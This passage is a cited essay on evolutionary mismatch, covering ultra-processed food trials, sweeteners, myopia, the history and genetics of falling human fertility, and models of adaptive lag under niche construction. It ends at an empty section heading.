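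They lost weight even on the ultra-processed diet, probably because it was healthier than their usual diet, in which ultra-processed food supplied about 67% of calories. The minimally processed diet again had fewer calories per gram, so UPDATE doesn't isolate the effect of processing any better than Hall's first trial did. But it does give a hint about the sellers' search. Ten people withdrew while on the minimally processed diet and none while on the ultra-processed one. Participants also rated the minimally processed food lower for flavour and for delivery and preparation. The ultra-processed foods were ones that supermarkets already sold successfully, and people found them easier to stick with even when both diets were free.

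### What "ultra-processed" measures

Several nutrition scientists doubt that these trials show the effect of processing itself. Louie (2026), in *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, objects that the ultra-processed category groups soft drinks with fortified plant milk and wholegrain bread containing emulsifiers, and that the diets in each trial differed in several ways at once. In a Japanese trial, nine men ate about 814 more kilocalories a day on the ultra-processed diet, which also had much less fibre. In a Copenhagen trial, the ultra-processed diet had 51 grams of added sugar per 1,000 kilocalories, compared with 2.5 grams in the other diet.

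Accounts of the Copenhagen trial disagree even about its results. Louie's summary lists increased body weight on ultra-processed food, but *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake* reports that the men's weight hardly changed on that diet and fell on the unprocessed one, with no significant difference in how much they ate.

*Exposure to processing from ultraprocessed diets and in feeding studies* calls energy density a confounder in three of the trials, a second difference between the diets that could have produced the result. This is a fair objection to governments warning people about processing, but it matters less to whether people have built a food supply that their appetites handle badly. The industry's search has largely produced dense, soft food, so density and softness may be how the new environment causes harm.

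The trials suggest a different kind of misfire from the one in the forager example, where syrup was chosen over figs because it was sweeter. People in Hall's ward stopped eating the ultra-processed food too late, though they did not like it much better than the other food. Fullness is a proxy for energy intake, and it probably worked fairly well when most food was bulky and slow to chew. *The sustained effect of texture-based eating rate on food intake* notes that people compensate poorly when someone secretly changes the energy density of their meals. If so, appetite fails partly because its stop signal depends on bulk and eating time. A supernormal attraction may also draw people to these products, but the feeding trials have not shown this.

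Food can also affect the body without misleading any drive. *Even when calories and nutrients match, ultraprocessed foods trigger a larger insulin surge* (Dolan, 2026) describes a trial in which adults ate an ultra-processed meal and a whole-food meal that matched on a dozen nutritional measures. After the ultra-processed meal, insulin rose more and the body was slower to start burning carbohydrate. The body also burned slightly more calories, so it is unclear whether the overall effect is to make people fatter.

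### Sweetness without sugar

Sweet taste is a proxy for energy. Saccharin, aspartame and similar sweeteners separate this proxy from its objective more completely than any candy does, because they taste sweet but supply almost no energy.

For someone who already eats too much, though, the lack of calories in artificial sweeteners is the reason to use them. In a trial that Janne de Ruyter and colleagues published in 2012, 641 Dutch children drank one small can a day, either sugared or artificially sweetened, without knowing which. Over 18 months, the children in the sugar-free group gained 6.35 kg on average and those in the sugar group 7.37 kg. The children in the sugar-free group therefore did not fully replace the missing calories with other food, again as one would expect if appetite tracks energy intake poorly.

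In 2023, the World Health Organization advised against using non-sugar sweeteners for weight control. Trials in its review found slightly lower weight among users, but studies that followed people for years linked sweeteners to higher weight and more diabetes. The WHO made its advice conditional because those longer studies are hard to interpret, since people who are gaining weight often switch to diet drinks.

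Whether sweeteners are a misfire depends on the standard. They fail at what sweetness was once good for, because they taste like food that isn't there, but they may be a modest success for a person who wants to stay slim and still enjoy a drink.

### Crowds and drinking water

Measles either kills people or leaves them immune for life, so the virus dies out without new people to infect. In the 1950s the statistician Maurice Bartlett estimated that it can persist only in a city of about 250,000 to 300,000 people or more, far larger than any hunter-gatherer band. In a smaller town the virus runs out of susceptible children and disappears until a traveller brings it back. In 2020 Ariane Düx and colleagues dated the split between measles and the cattle disease rinderpest to around the sixth century BC, using genetic material from a lung preserved in Berlin since 1912. Cities large enough to sustain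 measles were appearing at roughly that time.

Cities were deadly in many other ways too. The statistician William Farr calculated life expectancy at birth in 1841 as 45 years in largely rural Surrey, 37 in London and 26 in Liverpool. People still came, mainly for work. The drives that brought them arguably didn't misfire, because they often found wages and company. The infections were a side effect, like malaria in the yam fields, and people who had never been exposed to them had few defences.

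In one urban epidemic, a preference did lead to infection. In 1854 cholera spread through the Soho district of London from a pump in Broad Street. The physician John Snow traced the death of a widow to the pump, although she lived several miles away in Hampstead, where there was no cholera at the time. She had once lived in Soho and liked the taste of the pump's water so much that she had a bottle brought to her by cart every day. Taste and clarity are reasonable guides to whether a stream is safe to drink, but people can't use them to detect cholera bacteria from a leaking cesspool.

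### Short sight

Children's eyes grow until they focus properly, and what the child sees helps guide that growth. In short-sighted people the eyeball usually grows too long, so distant things look blurred. ProSocial World's tutorial on mismatch attributes this to life indoors. Human eyes evolved outdoors, where there were things to look at from arm's length to the horizon, but children now spend much of their time focusing on things nearby.

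A trial in Guangzhou supports at least part of this. Mingguang He and colleagues randomly assigned six of twelve primary schools to add a 40-minute outdoor class to every school day. Over three years, 30.4% of the children in those schools became short-sighted, compared with 39.5% in the others. The measured difference in eye length between the two groups was too small to be statistically significant. Going outside changes both how far children look and how much light reaches their eyes, so the trial can't determine which one matters. Experiments on chicks and monkeys suggest that bright light slows excessive eye growth. If so, the tutorial would be right that being indoors is harmful but at least partly wrong about why.

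Here a process of growth that relies on a cue from the surroundings goes wrong, which can happen without any drive misfiring. Parents may send children to school and keep them at their homework because education pays, and it often does.

ProSocial World describes another such process in people whose mothers were pregnant during the Dutch famine near the end of the Second World War. As adults, they had more diet-related disease than people born earlier or later. One explanation is that a fetus adjusts its metabolism to the food available during pregnancy, which used to be a good predictor of the food available later in life, but these children grew up with plenty to eat. The rival explanation is that starvation damaged them directly.

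### What a mismatch claim has to show

It is easy to make up a story in which some modern trouble was once an advantage. The philosophers Elisabeth Lloyd and Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, who wrote ProSocial World's tutorial, set out what evidence such a story needs:

- a particular population and a particular trait;
- evidence that the trait existed in the old environment, and that it raised fitness there if the claim is that it was an adaptation;
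- evidence that it does harm in the new environment;
- a mechanism that links the trait to its effects in each environment.

Ideally there would also be evidence that the trait is heritable. Few claims meet every test, and the tutorial treats support for a claim as a matter of degree.

The case of water insects and solar panels is well supported. The trait, attraction to polarised light, is easy to define, and the old environment still exists, so researchers could compare it directly with the new one. Eggs laid on a panel die, which is a clear loss of fitness. Adding white borders to the panels makes them less attractive to the insects, which supports the idea that the insects look for large unbroken surfaces.

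Atherosclerosis, the build-up of fatty deposits in the arteries, is much harder to explain as a mismatch. The disease can't itself be the evolved trait, because it may hardly have existed before farming. If it is a mismatch, it must come from other traits interacting with something in modern life, and nobody is sure which. It is also unclear which past environment to compare with the present, since human ancestors ate mostly plants at one time, more meat later, and grain and milk only in the last few thousand years. Infection and ordinary ageing are rival explanations. The best evidence for a mismatch is that people on the Trobriand Islands, who eat a largely pre-agricultural diet, have far fewer fatty deposits than people on a Western one, but they also differ from Westerners in much besides food. The mismatch claim could still be true, and according to the tutorial, it at least suggests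 which diets to test.

The evidence on overeating is stronger for the present than for the past. Randomised trials show that certain foods make people eat more, and they provide some evidence about the mechanism. A fullness signal based on bulk and chewing probably worked well enough for foragers, but nobody can measure how many children it helped them raise.

### Repairs

People have tried to fix some of these problems. The tutorial borrows four remedies from the economist Terry Burnham and the biologist Jay Phelan: add a better option, remove the bad one, alter the organism so that it no longer wants the bad one, or rely on willpower, which they expect to work least often. Sweeteners are an example of the first remedy, and sewers, which remove a hazard, are an example of the second.

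People trying to fix a harmful environment can also target a proxy for the harm, as London's first attempt at sewers shows. Edwin Chadwick, who led the sanitary reforms of the 1840s, believed that bad smells caused disease, so the authorities flushed the city's cesspools into the Thames, which also supplied much of its drinking water. This probably worsened the cholera epidemic of 1848–49, which killed about 14,000 Londoners. After the river stank through the summer of 1858, Parliament paid the engineer Joseph Bazalgette to build sewers that carried the waste far downstream. Smell was still the main motive, but the new sewers also removed the bacteria. London's last large outbreak, in 1866, mostly struck the East End, where the new system was unfinished.

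Spectacles correct the blurred image without changing the eye or the environment. That is usually enough, but very long eyeballs also raise the risk of retinal damage, which spectacles don't prevent. Outdoor lessons target the cause, but they help mainly before a child becomes short-sighted.

GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, alter the drive to eat. They imitate a hormone that the gut releases after a meal, so people feel full sooner and think about food less. In a large trial published in 2021, adults lost an average of 14.9% of their weight in 68 weeks on semaglutide and 2.4% on a placebo. In a follow-up, people had regained about two-thirds of the lost weight a year after they stopped taking it. While people take it, the drug strengthens the signal to stop eating, which seems to come too late when food is dense and soft. The food in shops stays the same, and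 companies keep looking for products that sell.

People make these repairs, such as wearing glasses, for health, comfort or clear sight, and rarely to have more descendants. Laland and Brown, in *Niche Construction, Human Behavior, and the Adaptive-Lag Hypothesis*, count this ability to buffer a mismatch among their reasons to doubt that the human adaptive lag is unusually large. But a repair may also leave the mismatched trait in place for good. RuBisCO, the enzyme that plants and many microbes use to capture carbon dioxide, evolved when the air had almost no oxygen. Living things then filled the atmosphere with oxygen, which reacts with the enzyme and causes damage. Organisms evolved ways to shield the enzyme and deal with the damage, but RuBisCO still reacts with oxygen more than two billion years later.

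## Did contraception break the link between human drives and reproduction?

Overeating usually harms people's health more than it reduces the number of children they have. Contraception prevents births directly, so it has become the favourite example of writers who think evolution failed to make humans want what it selected for. In the usual telling, natural selection gave people a desire for sex because sex led to babies. People then invented contraceptives, kept having sex and had fewer babies.

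Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, quotes a version of this story from Yudkowsky, who thinks that a late burst of technology, rather than farming, broke the link between human drives and reproduction. The changes Yudkowsky lists include contraception and faster cultural change. If contraceptives were the main cause, births should have held steady until effective ones arrived, and then fallen.

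### The fall began too early

As countries develop economically, death rates fall first and birth rates follow, which demographers call the demographic transition. For much of history women could have five to seven children, according to *The Global Decline in Human Fertility*, and infant deaths roughly cancelled out the births. France went through the transition before any other European country, according to the blog post *Low Birth Rates Won't Correct Themselves Genetically*. French births were already falling by the end of the eighteenth century, before rubber condoms arrived in the middle of the nineteenth and the pill went on sale in 1960. Swedish women had four to five children each until about 1875, when fertility began to fall there too. By the 1930s, fertility was too low to replace the population in Sweden, England and several other countries.

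Many couples limited births by withdrawal. In *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, a review of evolutionary research on the demographic transition, Colleran (2016) calls natural methods such as withdrawal critical to many fertility declines and thinks that all populations have probably tried to control births somehow. Contraceptive use does not always go with smaller families. In sub-Saharan Africa, users often have more children than non-users, perhaps because some use contraceptives to space births rather than to stop having children.

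Modern methods are more reliable than withdrawal, and women can use many of them without a man's cooperation, so these methods probably made fertility fall further and faster. But couples who practised withdrawal before modern methods arrived were already giving up some pleasure to avoid a child, so they must have had a reason to want fewer children that didn't depend on the technology.

### Fertility now

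The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years and a single year's birth rates applied throughout. A population replaces itself at a rate of about 2.1 where few children die, and closer to 2.2 worldwide. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) puts the world average at about 5 in 1950 and a little above 2 today. Two-thirds of people now live in countries where the rate is below 2.

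| Place | Children per woman | Date |
|---|---|---|
| World (UN estimate) | 2.25 | 2024 |
| Turkey | 1.48 | Latest in June 2025 |
| Iran | 1.44 | Latest in June 2025 |
| Japan | 1.14 | 2025 |
| Colombia | 1.06 | Latest in June 2025 |
| Singapore | 0.87 | 2025 |
| South Korea | 0.80 | 2025 |

Turkey, Iran and Colombia all have lower fertility rates than the United States, according to figures quoted in *The global fertility crisis is worse than you think* (Pielke, 2025). Japan's rate has fallen for ten years in a row (Japan Herald, *Japan births, fertility rate hit record lows in 2025*). Singapore's rate was 1.24 a decade ago, and Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that the government has committed close to S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in the 2026 financial year. South Korea is a partial exception because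 its rate rose by 0.05 in 2025, which The Korea Times calls a possible turning point in *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026).

Small rises like South Korea's are hard to interpret, because the yearly fertility rate also depends on when women have children. If the average age of mothers rises by a tenth of a year every year, annual births run about 10% lower than they otherwise would, even if every woman ends up with as many children as before. When mothers' average age stops rising, the rate recovers. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) counts 55 countries and territories where the rate had fallen below 1.5 children per woman by 2006. In 40 of them it later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest point, but 32 of these have since dropped back below 1.5. Geruso and Spears look instead at how many children each generation of women had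 over their lifetimes, and report that this number has not rebounded where it has fallen low.

The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), still the UN's current edition as of October 2026, gives an 80% probability that world population will peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier. Its central projection is a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056 and think humanity is probably below replacement already. Aris reports that 37 countries recently recorded 9.3% fewer births than the UN had projected, which favours the lower forecast. It is harder to determine whether world fertility is already below replacement. *Human Extinction* (2025) lists three current estimates, 2.2, 2.25 and 2.29 births per woman, and small errors in counting births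 could put the true figure on either side of replacement.

### Infanticide, neglect and the wish for children

Sotala thinks the standard story is wrong about the past, because people limited their families long before contraceptives, often by killing newborns. Sotala quotes *The Anthropology of Childhood*, which reports that the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, disposed of about a fifth of their children, and that the Tapirapé of Brazil allowed three children per family. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, fieldworkers in the 1980s found that 54 of 141 births had ended in infanticide. Parents did not have to kill a baby actively, because it would die if nobody looked after it.

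A desire for sex was never enough to produce descendants. Sotala distinguishes three desires that evolution gave people: to have sex, to have children, and to care for children, including other people's. Contraceptives interfere only with the first desire's outcome, by preventing sex from leading to pregnancy. Sotala cites a 2022 study in which only 22% of respondents neither had children nor wanted any.

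Family size has also varied with how much support children need and how much work they can do. Farmers, whose children can herd animals or work in the fields when they are young, have many children. Foragers have few, and these depend on adults well into their teens. Sotala draws on the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that rich societies are returning to the habits of foragers. If so, people are weighing children against other things much as they always have, and choosing to have fewer because children are now expensive.

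A commenter under Sotala's post accepted most of these facts but thought the argument still held. People's drives may be the same as before and still produce far fewer descendants than they used to. The commenter guessed that foragers had at least enough surviving children to replace themselves.

Infanticide may have increased some parents' fitness, which strengthens this reply. A forager who had to carry her children from camp to camp might have lost both if she kept a second baby born too soon after the first. Letting the newborn die could have left her with more surviving children. A couple in Singapore who stop at one child are not protecting that child from starvation, so they may not gain descendants by limiting births.

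Sotala conceded much of this in reply, agreeing that a behaviour can continue after its effect on fitness has changed. But Sotala rejected the stronger claim that humans now do something completely divorced from what evolution selected them to do. Sotala also gave the fall in births less weight than the commenter did, because most people still want children and the fall is recent.

### Four generations in Uppsala

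Parents with two children might still end up with more great-grandchildren than parents with five, if they spend more on each child and the advantage passes to later generations. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* reports evidence from three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries of a trade-off between the number of children people had and those children's chances of growing up and reproducing.

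The best test in a modern society comes from Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*. They followed 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and used national registers to trace all their descendants born by the end of 2009. The original cohort averaged 1.7 children each, and most had finished having children before the pill arrived.

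Children from small families did better at school, were more likely to go to university and earned more. School marks were about a third of a standard deviation higher in families with one or two children than in families with seven or more. The benefits were greatest where the parents already had high status, and they persisted, though weaker, down to the great-grandchildren of the parents who had kept their families small.

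To measure long-term fitness, Goodman and colleagues estimated how many more children each living descendant would have at 2009 birth and death rates. They multiplied this by the descendant's relatedness to the original cohort member (½ for a child, ¼ for a grandchild, ⅛ for a great-grandchild) and added up the results. For example, a woman might have children who have finished having children, four grandchildren expected to have 0.5 more children each, and three great-grandchildren expected to have 1.7 each. Her score would be 4 × ¼ × 0.5 + 3 × ⅛ × 1.7, or about 1.1.

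The score rose in a straight line with the number of children a person had, even among the largest families. If small families were an advantage in the long run, it should have peaked at a moderate number. The number of children accounted for 71% of the variation in the score. Larger families did not make grandchildren or great-grandchildren less likely to survive, marry or reproduce.

This finding comes from one part of one country with an unusually strong welfare state, and people with many children may have differed from others in health or in what they wanted. Goodman and colleagues cite earlier studies in America and Europe that followed families for a shorter time and found much the same, but Bolund et al. (2017) contrast the finding with conflicting results from other populations. A small-family line might gain from a disaster that only the wealthy survived, but Colleran notes that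 modellers have found it extremely difficult to construct conditions in which such lines outcompete others. On present evidence, having few children in a rich country reduces fitness, with no later gain to offset the loss.

The result fits an explanation by the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan. Selection gave people a drive to seek wealth and status and to balance the number of their children against these, because wealth and status used to predict which children would survive and reproduce. In a modern economy, parents can spend almost without limit on making their children competitive, while nearly all children survive anyway. Parents still have fewer children for the sake of status, but this no longer brings them extra descendants, so on this view the proxy that failed was mainly status rather than sex.

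The children nonetheless benefit from smaller families. In a rural area of Aragón, Spain, some couples stopped having children once they had as many as they wanted. *Rethinking the Fertility Transition in Rural Aragón (Spain) Using Height Data* finds that their children grew up taller on average than the children of couples who did not limit their families this way.

### How a small-family norm can spread

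Kaplan's account explains why a family might choose to have few children, but not why the habit spread to people with little wealth to protect. Several models explain the spread as a result of cultural niche construction. People who value schooling build a society with more schools, and their children inherit that society. These children learn from teachers, friends and strangers as well as from their parents, and this changes which other ideas can catch on.

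Suppose, in a hypothetical population, that some couples want two children, the rest want three, and everyone copies their parents. If 5% of adults hold the two-child norm, only 3.4% of the next generation grow up with it, because the other families have more children, and the norm eventually dies out. Now suppose that each child from a three-child family also has one teacher, drawn at random from the adults. If the teacher holds the two-child norm, the child adopts it with probability *h*. Children from two-child families keep their parents' norm, whatever the teacher's norm.

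With *h* at 0.1, the norm still shrinks, from 5% to 3.9%. With *h* at 0.5, it grows to 5.8% and keeps growing until everyone holds it. The threshold for growth is exactly one third, however common the norm already is. Natural selection favours the three-child families equally in both cases, but when schools have enough influence, the norm gains more holders through schooling than it loses because its holders have fewer children.

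In the first model in this series, Yasuo Ihara and Marcus Feldman assumed that people learn more from adults other than their parents as the population's average education rises. If parents had even a slight tendency to pass on a taste for education, a preference for small families could spread along with it. Jeremy Kendal and colleagues extended the model to include natural selection against small families and people's tendency to conform to a high-fertility norm. The preference for small families could still take over, provided people learned a lot from their peers and the tendency to conform was weak.

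Elhanan Borenstein and colleagues divided their model's population into connected groups, so a less educated group could pick up the small-family norm from its neighbours at a lower level of education than it would have needed alone. This may help explain why fertility declines tend to start among the educated and reach neighbouring populations at ever lower levels of development. In several of the models, births start to fall some time after deaths do, as happened historically. In a model by Laurel Fogarty and colleagues, norms do not bring fertility down when people can't easily learn from their peers. The Old Order Anabaptists in the United States, who live somewhat apart from their neighbours and often have large families, seem to fit this result.

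Colleran points out that most of these models assume that high-status people have fewer children. They can explain how small families spread, but Kaplan's account or something like it is needed to explain why they began. The models also treat contraceptive use as evidence of wanting a small family, which the African evidence contradicts. It is also hard to separate the effects of new ideas from those of new costs, because schools bring both.

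Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick found that none of the common explanations, such as income, housing costs and women's education, fits the worldwide pattern. They conjecture that modernity itself is responsible because it "makes a third child expensive and childlessness cheap". If they are right, people made the environment that lowered their fertility, although nobody built large organizations or created formal credentials in order to have fewer children.

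### Whether selection will refit the drive

Selection might eventually produce people who want larger families. How quickly depends on heritability, the share of the variation among people in a population that is associated with genetic differences. There is some theoretical reason to expect the heritability of fertility to be close to zero, because genes for having more children should long ago have replaced their rivals, leaving no differences for selection to act on, as Collins and Page (2019) explain in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future*. But *Genetics and Reproductive Behaviour*, a review, reports a series of studies that found it above zero, which means selection is still going on. Collins and Page used a heritability of 0.3. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* cites a lower estimate of about 0.15,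 from a study of birth intervals.

The breeder's equation converts such a number into a rate of change:

R = h² × S

R is the change in a trait over one generation, h² is the trait's heritability (not the *h* of the schools example), and S is the difference between the parents' average, weighted by how many children they have, and the average for all adults.

Suppose that among 100 women, 20 have no children, 20 have one, 35 have two, 20 have three and 5 have four. They have 170 children, or 1.7 each. But the average child comes from a family with 2.47 children, because large families contain more of the children. The difference, 0.77, is the selection differential, S. With a heritability of 0.3, fertility rises by 0.23 per generation and goes from 1.7 to 2.1 in about two generations. With a heritability of 0.15, the same rise takes three or four generations, or roughly a century.

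These figures assume that nothing else changes. World fertility fell from 3.3 in 1990 to about 2.25 in 2024. That drop of roughly one child in a single generation is more than four times the faster of the two genetic gains. The calculation also depends on how much family sizes vary. If half of all women had one child and half had two, S would be only 0.17. At a heritability of 0.15, selection would then need about 24 generations to raise fertility to 2.1. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* argues that widespread birth control has reduced the opportunity for selection, though growing childlessness increases it.

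Collins and Page did a similar calculation for the whole world. According to *How Long Will Population Fall?*, they projected that fertility would start to rise again around 2060 and reach 2.21 by 2100, compared with 1.82 if heritability is left out. They assumed that the average would otherwise stop falling near replacement, which now looks optimistic. Collins and Oliver Richards had suggested in an earlier working paper, quoted in First Things' *Fertility Is Going to Go Up* (2013), that a recent rise in rich countries was the start of such a recovery. Fertility has since fallen again in most of the countries that had recovered from very low levels, so that early support is gone. But this hardly tests the genetic prediction, because a decade or two is less than one generation.

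*Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues, 2022) showed that a population can keep shrinking even if parents with many children tend to have children who do the same, so large families will not necessarily become the norm. Suppose couples in a religious group have three children each, or 1.5 per adult. If 40% of the children leave and adopt the majority's habits, only 0.9 per adult remain, and the group shrinks. A modelling study by Martin Kolk and colleagues, which Colleran reviews, found that high fertility takes over if children closely follow their parents, and that low fertility lasts only if new ways of life that favour small families keep appearing.

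If selection does adapt people to contraception, it will probably act more on the wish for children than on the desire for sex. *Perpetually Declining Population?* argues that selection on this wish used to be weak, because sexual desire and cultural taboos produced children whether or not people wanted them. Now that people can choose, those who badly want children leave more descendants than those who don't. The argument is plausible, but the paper also predicts that other influences will hide the effect in national birth figures for now.

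### Which part of the story survives

Contraceptives let people have sex without reproducing, but this is only a minor part of why births fell. The decline began too early for contraceptives to be the main cause. Sotala is also right that people have always wanted things besides sex, including children, and most people still want children.

The more general claim still holds, that drives which once led people to leave many descendants now lead them to leave fewer, in conditions where they could easily raise more. The Uppsala study is the best evidence for this, because it followed families long enough to look for a delayed reproductive benefit from having fewer children and did not find one. People largely created those conditions themselves, often while trying to do well by their children. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the number of descendants is the right measure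 of success, since the smaller families in Uppsala raised children who were better educated and better off.

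## Does remaking the environment usually improve or worsen an organism's fit to it?

Evolutionary scientists disagree about how typical the Uppsala families are of modern life. Some think people have built a world their minds were never fitted to. Others think people mostly build to suit themselves, so a city may fit them about as well as the savanna did.

In 1987, the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby argued for a mismatch between the human mind and modern life. Human ancestors spent most of the last two million years hunting and gathering in small groups, so selection should have adapted their minds to that life and "not necessarily to the twentieth-century industrialized world". Evolutionary psychologists who took this view added that mental mechanisms change slowly because each depends on many genes that evolved to work together.

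In 2006 Laland and Brown named this view the adaptive-lag hypothesis and rejected it. They accept that every organism lags somewhat, because evolution responds to changes that have already happened, but they deny that humans lag unusually far behind. They think niche construction generally improves the match between an animal's behaviour and its environment. They also suspect that humans lag less than other primates, but offer no measurements.

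The dispute affects how scientists study people. Human behavioural ecologists assume that people adjust their behaviour to leave as many descendants as their circumstances allow. Monique Borgerhoff Mulder tested a model of this kind on marriages among the Kipsigis of Kenya, and it predicted fairly well when women would marry a man who already had a wife. If the adaptive lag is large, such models should fail in industrial cities, but Laland and Brown see no evolutionary reason to expect them to fail there.

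### Building and repairing

Laland and Brown start from the fact that people build things to suit themselves. A cup is useful to an animal with a dexterous hand that easily reaches its mouth, and useless to almost any other. Much human building is also counteractive, meaning that it offsets changes in the environment. Freezers keep food available for later, as stores of acorns do for squirrels. Clothes and fires keep people about equally warm in very different climates, so a change of climate puts little new selection on their bodies. The thick walls of termite mounds similarly keep the larvae within a narrow range of temperatures.

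Termites that built bad mounds left fewer offspring, so selection acted against bad mounds over a vast number of generations. Most human inventions are too new to have gone through similar selection. They spread if people buy, copy or enjoy them, whether or not they help people survive and reproduce. Cola, for example, is as easy to drink as water, but that doesn't make it as good for the body.

Laland and Brown tend to treat these two tests as one. They write that human niche construction typically brings immediate fitness benefits to builders and buyers, citing logging companies that get rich and families who enjoy safe, comfortable wooden houses. But wealth and comfort are only proxies for fitness. They may once have led to more surviving children, but whether they still do is in dispute.

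Building can also help each builder and still leave the population worse off. Sotala gives a textbook example in which some bushes evolve trunks. A bush with a trunk shades its neighbours and gets more of the water and nutrients, so trees replace bushes. Once every plant is a tree, they all shade each other and put into wood the energy that used to go into fruit, so the average plant has fewer offspring than before. Laland and Brown expect niche construction to raise the builder's own fitness in the short term, and it did so for each early tree, even though the trees together made the species' environment worse.

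Their second reason is that people use culture to fix the problems it causes, as when they built drains in crowded towns. Theoretical models suggest that cultural responses are usually faster than genetic ones, and often fast enough to make genetic change unnecessary. Laland and Brown point out that, as a side effect, genes that would be harmful without these fixes can become more common. Spectacles, for example, weaken selection against genes for short sight, which does little harm as long as people can get spectacles.

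They acknowledge that people may fail to make a repair because it costs too much or because they don't know what is causing the trouble. People may also not feel that anything is wrong. Londoners could smell that the Thames was foul, but a couple who are happy with one child have nothing to repair, even if their government is worried about the birth rate.

### How fast genes follow

Where culture fails, Laland and Brown expect natural selection to change people's genes, as it did among dairy farmers. They think this can happen much faster than biologists used to believe. A review of 63 studies covering 62 species found a median selection gradient of 0.16, which means that an individual one standard deviation above average in a trait leaves about 16% more offspring than average. Laland and Brown write that selection of that strength would change a trait by one standard deviation (roughly 7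 centimetres for men's height) in about 25 generations, or 500 years in humans.

The figure assumes that a quarter of the variation in the trait is heritable, which gives 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.04 standard deviations per generation. It also assumes that selection pushes in the same direction for all 25 generations, which may be uncommon. In *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, a review of models of fast adaptation, Kopp and Matuszewski (2013) report that measured rates of evolution are lower over many generations than over a few.

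Even when evolution is fast, genes have had little time to respond to the newest changes. The contraceptive pill has been on sale for about three human generations, in which a trait evolving at this rate would move by 0.12 standard deviations. Fast evolution can also require many deaths. Kopp and Matuszewski mention a drought in which the average beak size of Darwin's finches rose by 0.66 standard deviations while 85% of the birds died.

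Laland and Brown point out that some traits known to have evolved quickly are elaborate and depend on many genes, and that nobody knows the genes behind most of the proposed mental mechanisms. These points answer a possible objection from evolutionary psychologists, that minds are more complex than beaks. *The Niche Construction Perspective: Implications for evolution and human behaviour* (Laland, Kendal and Brown, 2007) adds evidence from the human genome. Geneticists had found nearly 2,000 genes with signs of strong selection in the past 100,000 years, and more than 15% of the inferred selection events involved genes that affect nerve cells. Over the same period people lived through an ice age, and they brought other challenges on themselves by spreading around the world, taking up farming, crowding together and catching diseases from their animals.

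This is good evidence that human brains did not stop evolving in the Stone Age, although the three authors warn that the statistical tests were still at an early stage of development. It is weaker evidence that people fit their surroundings well. Selection favours a gene only when people without it have fewer surviving children. So if human activity caused most of this selection, the genes also show how often people created conditions that many of them were badly suited to.

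### Chasing a moving optimum

A standard model from quantitative genetics, the study of traits influenced by many genes, makes the disagreement more precise. In the model, fitness is highest at one value of a trait, the optimum, and falls on both sides of it in a bell-shaped curve. The environment keeps changing, so the optimum moves by k each generation.

Kopp and Matuszewski describe what happens next. At first the population is close to the optimum, selection is weak and the average trait hardly changes, so the optimum pulls ahead. As the gap widens, selection gets stronger, until the population evolves exactly as fast as the optimum moves. From then on it follows at a constant distance and never catches up. That distance is:

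lag = k(ω² + P)/G

Here ω² is the width of the fitness peak, which is large if deviations from the optimum do little harm. P is the variance of the trait in the population, and G is the part of that variance that offspring inherit. The formula follows because selection moves the average by G × lag/(ω² + P) each generation, and the lag is steady when this equals k. *Global change, life‐history complexity and the potential for evolutionary rescue* gives a more general version for animals with separate larval and adult stages.

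If the trait is measured in standard deviations, P is 1. *Increase in body size is correlated to warmer winters*, a study of a songbird, takes 11 as the average ω² from earlier research. If G is 0.4, an invented but ordinary value, the lag is k × (11 + 1)/0.4, or 30k.

| | Slow change | Fast change |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of the optimum per generation (k) | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Steady lag, in standard deviations | 0.3 | 3 |
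| Average fitness lost because of the lag | 0.4% | 31% |

In the slow case, the optimum takes 100 generations to move by one standard deviation, and the lag hardly lowers fitness. In the fast case, the lag is ten times as large but the loss of fitness is more than 80 times as large, because fitness falls slowly near the optimum and more steeply farther from it. Kopp and Matuszewski think populations can rarely keep up with more than about 0.1 standard deviations per generation, which is close to the rate in the fast case. Beyond that limit, they think, populations shrink and usually die out.

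Laland and Brown's reasons correspond to different parts of the formula. Building to suit oneself and repairing the damage both reduce k, because people then experience only part of the change. Kopp and Matuszewski report the same effect in animals that can adjust to new conditions within their lifetimes. If culture cancelled 90% of the fast change, people would be left with the slow one. The genetic response depends on G. In these terms, the adaptive-lag hypothesis is that technology has raised k much more than culture has lowered it. Testing this would require measuring k for a trait such as appetite or the wish for children, which neither side has done.

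Under this model, the selection gradient of 0.16 also implies a lag. *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient* estimates how far animals are from their optimum by multiplying the selection gradient by ω² + P. With the values used here, this implies a lag of about 1.9 standard deviations and a loss of about 14% of average fitness. Laland and Brown cite the gradient to show that genes respond quickly, but if the selection were steady, it would also mean that wild populations are often far from their optimum. This supports their claim that a human lag would not be unusual, but not the idea that such lags are small.

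These results rest on the strong assumptions that the optimum moves at a constant speed in one direction, that the trait depends on many genes with small effects, and that G stays constant. However, *Strong amplification of quantitative genetic variation* notes that a steadily moving optimum can keep genetic variation well above its usual level, which would shorten the lag. The population also needs time to reach its steady lag. In the example, getting halfway takes about 20 generations, so supermarkets are too recent for people to have reached a steady lag behind them. After ten generations of fast change, the optimum would have moved by one standard deviation and the population by only 0.14 standard deviations.

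When organisms change their own environment, the most doubtful assumption is that k doesn't depend on them. Lewontin's first pair of equations also assumes that the environment changes regardless of what the organisms are like. But companies test their recipes on people's actual appetites, so if those appetites evolved, companies would find new recipes to suit them, and the optimum might move away again.

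### Population growth as evidence

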